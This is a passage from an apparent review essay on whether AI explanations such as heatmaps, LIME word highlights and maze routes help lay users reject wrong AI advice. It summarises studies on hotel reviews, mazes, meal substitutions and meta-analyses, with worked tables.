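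Participants barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy when they rated each case. The correlation was 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 between trustworthiness and estimated accuracy, and 0.87 between trust and estimated accuracy, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together. The researchers therefore merged the trust and trustworthiness ratings. People may not separate these ideas in everyday thinking, or they may simply have moved three neighbouring sliders to about the same place. In either case, lay users who are asked whether a prediction is "trustworthy" may only be repeating whether they think it is right.

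### A comparison with and without the map

Everyone in this study saw a saliency map, so we can't tell from it what the map contributed. Another experiment on skin images compared people who saw a map with people who didn't. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photos, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of them. One group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, another also saw a Grad-CAM map, and two more groups saw other kinds of explanation. The figures below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without AI.

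| | Prediction and confidence | With Grad-CAM as well |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 |
| All photos | +4.8 | +5.5 |

The map made the AI's correct answers slightly more helpful and its errors slightly more harmful. One would expect this pattern if the map made the AI a little more persuasive without helping anyone spot its mistakes. But the differences are tiny, and the map may have had no effect. The overall gap is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about two points, judging by the intervals that Xu and colleagues report. People clearly accepted many of the AI's errors whether or not they saw a map.

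## Highlighted words in reviews: LIME and the acceptance of wrong advice

A highlighted word is easier to inspect than a red patch on a heatmap, because a reader who sees "luxury" in colour knows exactly which part of the text influenced the classifier. Text is therefore a good place to test whether explanations help lay users catch a classifier's errors.

### Hotel reviews with the label hidden or shown

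*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers had written the other half as fakes. A classifier trained on 80% of the reviews labelled the remaining 320 with 87% accuracy. It gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, so Lai and Tan could highlight the words with the largest weights without needing LIME to estimate the weights.

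Participants from Mechanical Turk practised on three reviews and then judged 20 more as genuine or deceptive. Eighty people used each display. Some displays hid the classifier's label and showed only an explanation, which was either two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, or the ten words with the largest weights, highlighted in one colour or in shades of blue. The colours didn't show which label a word supported. Other displays showed the label, either alone or with something added. One of these coloured words at random.

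| Display | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Explanation without the label | roughly 54% to 58% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and random highlights | about 69% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and the statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The figure for random highlights comes from a reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025). The range for explanations without the label follows from another in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026).

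Without the label, highlights added about five or six points to the accuracy of people who were otherwise guessing. This small gain may have come from the practice reviews. One of these was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. The label alone added 11 points, and adding highlights to it raised accuracy by another 11.

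Most of that second gain didn't depend on which words were coloured. Guo and colleagues estimate that the real highlights raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), while random highlights, which contain no information about the review or the classifier, raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

A more likely explanation is that any added detail made the label more convincing. Lai and Tan also measured how often participants gave the same answer as the classifier, which they call trust, though it is closer to reliance. Agreement was 78.7% with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones. Given the accuracy figures, people who saw real highlights followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. People who saw only the label followed right labels more often than wrong ones, so given their accuracy, they followed at most 66% of the wrong ones. Each display had only about 200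 answers to wrong labels, so these estimates could be off by several points, but they suggest that highlights increased over-reliance.

The difference between how often people followed right labels and how often they followed wrong ones was significant with random highlights but not with real ones. This seems to count against Lai and Tan's interpretation of why people agreed with the labels more often when the highlights were real. They take the higher agreement as a sign that people could extract valuable information from the real highlights, but such information should have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

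Participants also followed the classifier more when the interface falsely stated that it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when it stated no accuracy. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced agreement with the classifier by about ten points and removed the effect.

### A genuine review with suspicious words

To see why highlights don't expose a wrong label, suppose that a real guest writes: "My husband and I came to Chicago for our anniversary. Pure luxury! The bathroom was small but the bed was great." A classifier like the one above adds up its word weights and labels the review deceptive if the total is above zero. The weights here are invented:

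| Word | Weight towards "deceptive" |
|---|---|
| Chicago | +0.8 |
| husband | +0.6 |
| luxury | +0.5 |
| my | +0.4 |
| bathroom | −0.5 |
| small | −0.4 |
| great | −0.3 |

The total is +1.1, so the label is "deceptive". An interface that shows only the words supporting the label will colour "Chicago", "husband", "luxury" and "my". A woman describing her anniversary trip could use all of these words, but a reader can easily see them as signs of deception, because someone paid to praise a hotel she has never visited might well name the city, invent a husband and write about luxury.

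The reader could test the explanation by deleting "Chicago". The total would fall to +0.3, confirming that the word affected the score. To judge whether it should have counted against this guest, she would also need to know how common the word is in both kinds of review. Suppose it appears in 60 of every 100 deceptive reviews and 30 of every 100 genuine ones. The classifier is then right to use it as a cue. Still, 30 of the 90 reviews that contain it are genuine. The highlight looks the same in all 90, and nothing else in the display shows whether this review is one of the 30.

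The reader's own ideas about suspicious words may not help either. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) points out that genuine and deceptive reviews often share vocabulary and sentiment, so the highlighted words often reflect correlations the model has learned rather than cues readers associate with credibility. "Chicago" is the best-known example. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) uses large language models to look for the broader language patterns behind such words. Knowing the pattern would make the cue easier to understand, but it would still be a tendency with exceptions, such as our guest.

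A reader might also reject the label because a highlighted word seems like a bad reason for it. That can be sensible, but it doesn't necessarily catch errors, because an AI can be right for a bad reason. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-related words. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

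### An AI about as accurate as its users

Detecting deception in hotel reviews is unusually hard, since people working alone do little better than chance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks that people can do, and an AI that was about as good at them as people were, for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They had noticed that in all eight earlier studies they compared, including Lai and Tan's, the AI alone did better than people working with it. Explanations had improved people's scores, but accepting every answer from the AI would have improved them more.

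As with the deepfake detectors, persuasion alone can raise people's scores when the AI is more accurate than they are. The table below compares that case with one in which the person and the AI are equally accurate. It assumes that a woman judges 100 reviews and that her errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's label at a fixed rate, whether the AI is right or wrong.

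| | AI 87% accurate, woman 51% | Both 84% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, woman wrong | 43 reviews | 13 reviews |
| AI wrong, woman right | 7 reviews | 13 reviews |
| Her score if she never switches | 51 | 84 |
| Her score if she switches 30% of the time | 62 | 84 |
| Her score if she switches 60% of the time | 73 | 84 |

The first column comes close to Lai and Tan's results for the label alone (61.9%) and the label with highlights (72.5%), so doubling the rate of switching could have produced the whole gain. In the second column, she gains as many correct answers by switching as she loses. Her score can rise only if she switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, so the matched test measures the skill that explanations are supposed to support.

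Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Participants either classified 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people without AI help scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the LSAT. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. On the reviews, they also earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

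One group worked alone. All the others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation:

- **One-sided:** the words or arguments that supported the AI's answer
- **Two-sided:** the same for the AI's top two answers, in different colours
- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the AI's confidence was high and two-sided when it was low

LIME chose the highlighted words in the reviews, except in one additional adaptive condition, where a researcher selected the phrases by hand. LIME could not produce sensible explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote matching arguments for the wrong options.

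With confidence alone, people and AI together did better than either did separately on all three tasks. On beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Explanations added nothing significant to this. One-sided highlights gave 88% on beer (p = 0.24), and the differences on books (p = 0.22) and the LSAT (p = 0.64) were also small enough to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues later estimated the effect of each explanation on the reviews, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

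| Explanation | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, LIME | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Two-sided, LIME | −2 (−3 to −1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Adaptive, LIME | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Adaptive, phrases chosen by a researcher | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The intervals are narrow, so the lack of a measured gain from highlights isn't due to the experiment being too small. Participants still liked the hand-picked phrases. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

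### Right and wrong advice separately

The AI mislabeled only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, so average accuracy might not show a drop in accuracy on those 8. For beer reviews and the LSAT, Bansal and colleagues found that one-sided explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. They conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer "regardless of its correctness".

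The book reviews don't fit this conclusion, because one-sided highlights raised accuracy on them by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books for themselves and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants with book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. This explanation may be right, but it was proposed after the results were known. Everyone in a task also saw the same seven or eight AI errors, so one or two unusual reviews could have changed the result, and a different set of beer reviews might have produced the same pattern as the books.

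The comments also suggest how highlights can make people miss errors. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% of those with beer reviews and 32% of those with book reviews said they used them to read faster. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI labels it positive and highlights the opening, someone who skims the coloured words may miss the complaint. Unlike in the hotel example, the evidence against the label is on the page, and the reader only has to keep reading to find it.

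The matched design is also limited because Bansal and colleagues chose a task that people do well, so highlights could add little. Guo and colleagues found that almost none of the explanations contained useful information about the reviews beyond what people's own answers reflected. The result is therefore strong evidence that highlights don't help people judge sentiment, but it can't show whether they would help with a task of medium difficulty, where readers can check the AI but often need a hint about where to look.

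### Adding the case against the label

If one-sided highlights persuade people by showing only the evidence for the AI's answer, an obvious remedy is to highlight the evidence against it too. Bansal and colleagues first tried these two-sided highlights in the pilot study for the beer reviews. They increased over-reliance less than one-sided highlights did, presumably because they drew attention to the negative ending as well as the positive opening. But they also helped less when the AI was right, so Bansal and colleagues tried the adaptive version.

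Adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but their accuracy didn't improve. This may be because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews and wrong on only 7, so readers who became equally suspicious of all 25 would reject more right labels than wrong ones. The adaptive version would have helped only if the second colour had also shown readers which labels to doubt.

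Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, used a second AI to supply the opposing case. They trained two classifiers on the same Chicago hotel reviews, one like Lai and Tan's and the other a small neural network. They then chose 20 of the 32 test reviews on which the two disagreed. The first classifier was right on 12 of these and the second on the other 8.

The study was preregistered and had 178 participants, about 45 in each of four groups. Everyone saw the first classifier's label, and three groups also saw words chosen by LIME:

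- only the words that supported the label
- the same words, followed by the second classifier's opposite label and the words that supported it
- the first classifier's words for and against its own label, in two colours

Participants who saw the second classifier's case accepted significantly fewer wrong labels than those who saw one-sided highlights (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than those who saw both sides from a single classifier (p = 0.009), so having more words to read doesn't fully explain the effect. This group also reported the lowest trust.

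Reingold and colleagues also expected people to agree with wrong labels more often when they saw one-sided highlights than when they saw the label alone, but the results did not support this. Their data don't confirm the harm that Bansal and colleagues found on beer reviews, although with 45 people per group and eight wrong labels, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

It is also unclear whether the opposing highlights caused the effect, because no group saw the second classifier's label without its words. Learning that another model disagrees is reason enough for doubt, so the coloured words may have added nothing. Some participants said they followed whichever version of the review had more highlighting, which is not a sensible way to weigh evidence. In the anniversary example, the opposing explanation would colour "bathroom", "small" and "great". The reader would then see four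 words against the guest and three in her favour, but still wouldn't know how much each should count.

### What the dissent cost

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduces over-reliance without making people less accurate. That is true of these 20 reviews, but their data suggest that participants also rejected more correct labels.

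They later gave the same reviews to 45 people without any AI, who scored 61%. Agreement with the hidden labels, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.115 for these people and 0.34 for those who saw one-sided highlights. For those who saw the dissent, it was about the same as for people with no AI. If accuracy was 61% in every group and people answered "real" about half the time, one can work out roughly how many labels each group's answers matched:

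| | One-sided highlights | With dissent (using the figures for people without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels followed (of 12) | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Wrong labels followed (of 8) | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers (of 20) | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The dissent prevented about one wrong label per person, but it also led each person to get about one label wrong that they would otherwise have got right. It seems to have cancelled the AI's influence, leaving people with their own judgement. Losing that influence did no harm because the first classifier was right on only 60% of these reviews, about as often as people by themselves. Given the size of the groups, the test could also have missed a real loss of about four points.

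The loss from showing dissent would be larger with a more accurate AI. If people followed right and wrong labels at the same rates on 100 ordinary reviews, of which the classifier gets 87 right, they would judge about 69 correctly with one-sided highlights and 63 with dissent. In practice, a second classifier would disagree on only about one review in ten, so its dissent would mark the reviews that deserve a closer look. Participants in this study couldn't use dissent that way because every review they saw had one.

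Reingold and colleagues also developed ways to produce a dissent for almost any review, which would remove that advantage. In one method, they give the review the opposite label, add it to a small training set and train a new classifier. With 160 training reviews, the new classifier gave the opposite verdict 99% of the time and was still 78% accurate on other reviews. But if they can produce a dissent for every label, right or wrong, a dissent doesn't indicate which labels are wrong. It would make people more sceptical in general, which helps only if they already relied on the AI too much.

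### More persuasion or better judgement

Berger and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory to separate these two effects in ten sets of data, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews. They looked at cases where a person and the AI disagree, and compared how often people switch when the AI is right (the hit rate, HR) with how often they switch when it is wrong (the false alarm rate, FAR):

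d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ · [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. The first number, d′, measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and it is zero for someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The second, c, measures general reluctance to take advice.

On average across the ten datasets, people who saw advice without explanations switched 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.4, so they could tell right advice from wrong, but not well. If an explanation only made the AI more persuasive, both rates would rise, for instance to 50% and 33%, and c would fall while d′ stayed the same. If it helped people judge the advice, d′ would rise.

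Four of the datasets also had a total of 16 conditions with explanations. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either number, so explanations did not consistently make people better at telling right advice from wrong, or more compliant. The estimates for the hotel, beer and book reviews are indirect. Different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer switching from the difference between the groups.

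Persuasion may also depend on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants answered first and then saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong and the explanation was in text, people without AI experience abandoned their own answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with it. This subgroup comparison needs repeating, but the less experienced group is closer to the ordinary reader of a review site or a news page.

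To avoid persuasion, Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each item separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. On the hotel reviews, this would have given an accuracy of about 68%, compared with 61.9% for people who saw the label alone. But it did worse than showing the label with highlights (72.5%), because the second person was right only slightly more often than chance. With the beer and book reviews, which people can judge for themselves, the procedure was about as accurate as showing the AI's answer with an explanation, or up to two percentage points more accurate.

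## Maze experiments and pooled evidence: when explanations reduce over-reliance

In most experiments on faces, skin photographs and reviews, explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. The best evidence that they can help comes from maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people looked for the way out of a maze with help from an AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. In large mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the AI's route.

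### Five studies with a simulated AI

Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. The researchers simulated the AI. In most of the studies, they made it right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the exit the AI chose. The line followed an open route when the AI was right and went through a wall when it was wrong.

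The 731 participants came from Prolific. They practised with feedback, so those who saw the line could learn that the exit was wrong if the line crossed a wall. They got no feedback during the main task.

| Study | What varied | People compared | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size, with or without the line | 340 | Lower with the line in large mazes, no clear difference in small and medium ones |
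| 2 | Coloured line or the same route in words | 340 (170 new) | Lower with the line in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the AI's mistakes were | 286 (31 new) | 0% with the most obvious display |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | Not the outcome |

The line substantially reduced over-reliance in large mazes. The reported estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, so converting them to percentages requires a starting point. If someone accepted 50% of the AI's wrong answers without the line, the first study's estimate implies they would accept about 15% with it (95% interval 6% to 29%). The fourth study repeated the comparison, and its estimate implies about 8% (3% to 15%).

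Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when a task is hard, but the first study doesn't firmly establish that difficulty matters. The estimate for medium mazes also favoured the line, and its interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as that in large mazes. In small mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so there was less over-reliance to reduce.

In the second study, some participants read the route as a list of steps ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the line, but people who read it accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. A correct and complete explanation can therefore fail to help if it takes too much work to follow. The list didn't clearly increase over-reliance either, so adding an explanation does not always make an AI more persuasive.

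The 0% in the third study comes from a display, seen by only 15 people, in which the line turned blue after passing through a wall. A program can draw such a line only if it can detect the illegal step, and then it could also reject the answer on its own. No photo detector can mark its own errors this way. Still, the result shows that people don't follow an AI blindly when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

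### What checking costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that people check the AI's answer when the benefit seems worth the effort. Accepting the answer takes no effort, but the answer is sometimes wrong. Checking it takes effort, either to solve the maze or to check the explanation.

For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points to someone and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer is worth 8 points on average. Solving a small maze takes 1 point of effort and solving a large one takes 5. Checking the AI's route takes 0.5 points if they trace the coloured line and 3 if they follow the written steps. If the route is illegal, which happens 20% of the time, they also have to solve the maze themselves. With a large maze and a coloured line, checking is worth 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 8.5 points on average, compared with 8 for accepting the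 answer unchecked.

| | Accept the answer | Solve the maze | Check the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, coloured line | 8 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Large maze, coloured line | 8 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Large maze, written steps | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Large maze, written steps, answer worth 30 | 24 | 25 | 26 |

In the small maze, a participant does better to solve the maze than to accept the AI's answer blindly, even without a coloured line, because solving it is worth 9. In the large maze, only the coloured line makes checking worthwhile. A larger reward can make even the written steps worth following, which fits the effect of the bonus in the fourth study.

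In the fifth study, participants chose between working with the AI's answer alone for 100 credits and working with an explanation for less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which people had no preference. People gave up more credits when the explanation saved more work. They gave up about 17 more for the coloured line in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for the written steps.

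By the same arithmetic, a more accurate detector can discourage people from checking its answers. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, accepting its answer to a large maze would be worth 9.5 points and checking the line only 9.25. She would stop checking, even though the explanation is as good as before, and would then accept every remaining error. This is reasonable if she cares only about her average score, but it is a problem for an editor, because a single fake on the front page may do far more harm than one wrong answer in a maze.

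### A route can be traced, but a red patch can't

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The AI finds a path, and the person only has to confirm that it never crosses a wall.

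Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers and looked for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 21 tests, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and the pair didn't beat the better of the two. In three more, including both kinds of task they list from Bansal and colleagues, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the pair did better than either alone. These five tests involved the maze and question answering, for instance with a supporting passage from Wikipedia.

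The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, and it is easy to call an explanation verifiable once it is known to have helped. Predicting results in advance would be a stricter test, and they offer one such prediction. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, they expect that a line to the AI's chosen exit won't help, because it doesn't rule out a shorter route to another exit, but that lines to all three exits will.

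Text highlights make some AI answers easier to check than others. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence with that fact in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Highlighted praise in a film review is much less useful for checking, because the reader still has to read the rest of the review.

A heatmap on a face is more like the highlighted film review than the maze route. A red patch over the mouth leads the reader to look there, but nothing she sees can prove the verdict. Badly malformed teeth are some evidence that the picture is fake, although real teeth can be odd and compression can distort them. She learns almost nothing from ordinary-looking teeth, since many synthetic faces have them. If the verdict is "real", no patch of normal skin can confirm it. The original photograph from which someone made the fake would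 be closer to the maze route, because she could compare the two pictures.

As in the maze example, if studying the patch subtracts half a point and leaves her as unsure as before, studying it is worth 7.5 points, compared with 8 for accepting the verdict. She has no reason to study it, and a better drawing of the same patch wouldn't change that. Vasconcelos and colleagues distinguish their lines from highlighted image patches, which give incomplete information about the classifier. They leave the question of whether their account extends to such patches to future work.

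This also explains why a task's difficulty alone isn't enough for explanations to reduce over-reliance. Hotel reviews are very hard for people to judge, yet the highlights that Lai and Tan tested seem to have increased over-reliance, probably because a coloured word doesn't make it any easier to find out whether a guest is lying.

Faithfulness matters less on this view. A line drawn by a different program would let people check the exit just as well, even though it wouldn't show how the AI found the exit. However, the maze studies made checking unusually dependable because an illegal line always meant a wrong exit, whereas a real system can reach the right answer by a bad route.

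### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also control when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people on Mechanical Turk were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for each of four substitutes.

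Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining displays used what Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements:

- **Commit first:** people answered by themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds
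- **On demand:** people had to click to see it

The researchers mainly compared these three designs as a group with the two immediate displays. The figures below refer to the task of choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate display | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

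The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still found the right ingredient much less often than people without AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over a simple delay. On the complete task, which included choosing the best substitute, over-reliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

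Forcing didn't improve accuracy over all the meals either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so, judging from the averages, people's accuracy when it was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. As with the dissenting explanations for hotel reviews, people relied on the AI less but didn't clearly get better at choosing when to follow it.

The meal study also does not fit well with the idea that people will check whenever checking takes little effort. When the AI was wrong, its list left out the main source of carbohydrates, which it had failed to recognise. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. About half of the people without AI knew the right ingredient, but of those who were immediately shown the AI's suggestion, only 8% chose the right ingredient. A missing item is harder to notice than a line through a maze wall, and people may not have thought of the list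 as something to check.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the averages only partly support this. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were lower too, but not significantly, and difficulty ratings were almost the same. People who trusted the AI less also did better when it was wrong. Catching an AI's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, so this finding doesn't show that effective designs have to be unpleasant.

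They also used a questionnaire to check whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people with a high score and from 3% to 6% among those with a low score. Only the first gain was significant. For finding the right ingredient, the gains were 21 and 17 points respectively, and both were significant. People with a low score therefore benefited too, at least on the easier part of the task.

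Every AI display in this study included an explanation, so the study can't show whether forcing people to think makes explanations more useful or would work equally well with the AI's suggestion alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. It covers 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

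People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result:

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of effects | 142 | 228 |
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

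Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. The result is strong evidence that adding the usual kind of explanation does little on average, but it doesn't rule out that a minority of explanations help a great deal. If verifiable explanations were as common as in Fok and Weld's list (5 of 29) and each raised performance by 0.5, the average would rise by less than 0.1, which is smaller than the uncertainty in these figures. The analysis also measures overall performance, which can hide changes in over-reliance.

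Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong with an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who can recognise the birds can check the AI's answers themselves, which is probably why they knew when to overrule it.

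Comparing experiments that had explanations with others that didn't is a weak test, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, directly compared AI help with and without explanations, using studies with 7,706 participants in total. Explanations improved task performance slightly on average. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but Haag grouped explanations by form, such as ratings of input features or similar examples, rather than by whether people could verify them. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average may be smaller.

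The most recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

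This finding doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, since making a better-than-human AI more persuasive would have the same effect. Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also excluded simple classifiers, so the result is little evidence about words highlighted by a conventional review classifier.

Explanations have also helped outside puzzles. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people answered questions about radiology reports with AI help, and their majority answers matched the experts' more often when the AI gave an explanation. However, this result doesn't distinguish cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

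### The case for giving up on explanations

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a large group of researchers from universities and technology companies argues that explaining a model after the fact is paradoxical. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model or from estimates of which inputs mattered. If an explanation matched the original model completely, they say, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation, but if it doesn't match, it is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. They propose that qualified experts test and certify AI systems instead. They object to explanations meant to give users trust, but accept that explanation tools can be useful for finding faults in a model.

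Their argument is a good reason not to treat a heatmap as an account of how a detector reaches its verdicts. But an explanation can be accurate about one verdict without describing the whole model, which is what LIME attempts. The maze results also show that an explanation can be useful without describing the model at all. The simulated AI had no reasoning for the line to represent, but the line still helped people reject wrong exits because they could compare it with the walls.

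Afroogh and colleagues could reply that a maze route is a solution to the problem, not an explanation of a model. That seems right, so the maze results don't support the use of heatmaps. They do show that a display beside a verdict can reduce over-reliance if it gives people something to check. Certification can't replace such a display, because it covers a detector's general accuracy and not its verdict on a particular photograph.

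## Explained warnings on news stories: effects on belief and sharing

People scrolling through a news feed usually believe or doubt a story without trying to judge it, and sometimes share it. If the platform's software classifies the story as false, a warning may appear below it, perhaps with reasons. Experiments on such warnings measure belief (how accurate people think a story is) and sharing (whether they would pass it on). Many of these experiments put warnings only on false stories, so the effects on true ones are easy to overlook.

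### Why true stories have to be counted

Suppose readers see 100 false stories and 100 true ones, and a warning system makes them more suspicious of everything:

| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| False stories believed (of 100) | 40 | 25 |
| True stories believed (of 100) | 70 | 50 |
| Correct judgements (of 200) | 130 | 125 |

Readers judge the news slightly worse with the warnings than without them, but a study that gave only the first row could report that warnings cut belief in false news by more than a third. The harm would be much greater in a feed with nine true stories for every false one. Out of 1,000 stories, readers would reject 15 more false ones and 180 more true ones.

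A meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found that readers are already biased towards scepticism, and that this bias is about twice as large for headlines with a picture, the usual format on social media, as for headlines alone. Warnings can also lead readers to assume that stories without one must be true, which *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review, describes as the "implied truth effect". This increases belief in true stories, but also in any false story that the system missed.

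### A fact-checker, an algorithm and a bar graph

*Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) reports two experiments with political headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Participants judged four false and four true stories while warnings were on display. Only the false stories had warnings, and some warnings named an algorithm that didn't exist.

The first experiment had 552 participants from Mechanical Turk. One group saw no warnings, and the others saw one of these:

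- "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com", which are fact-checking websites
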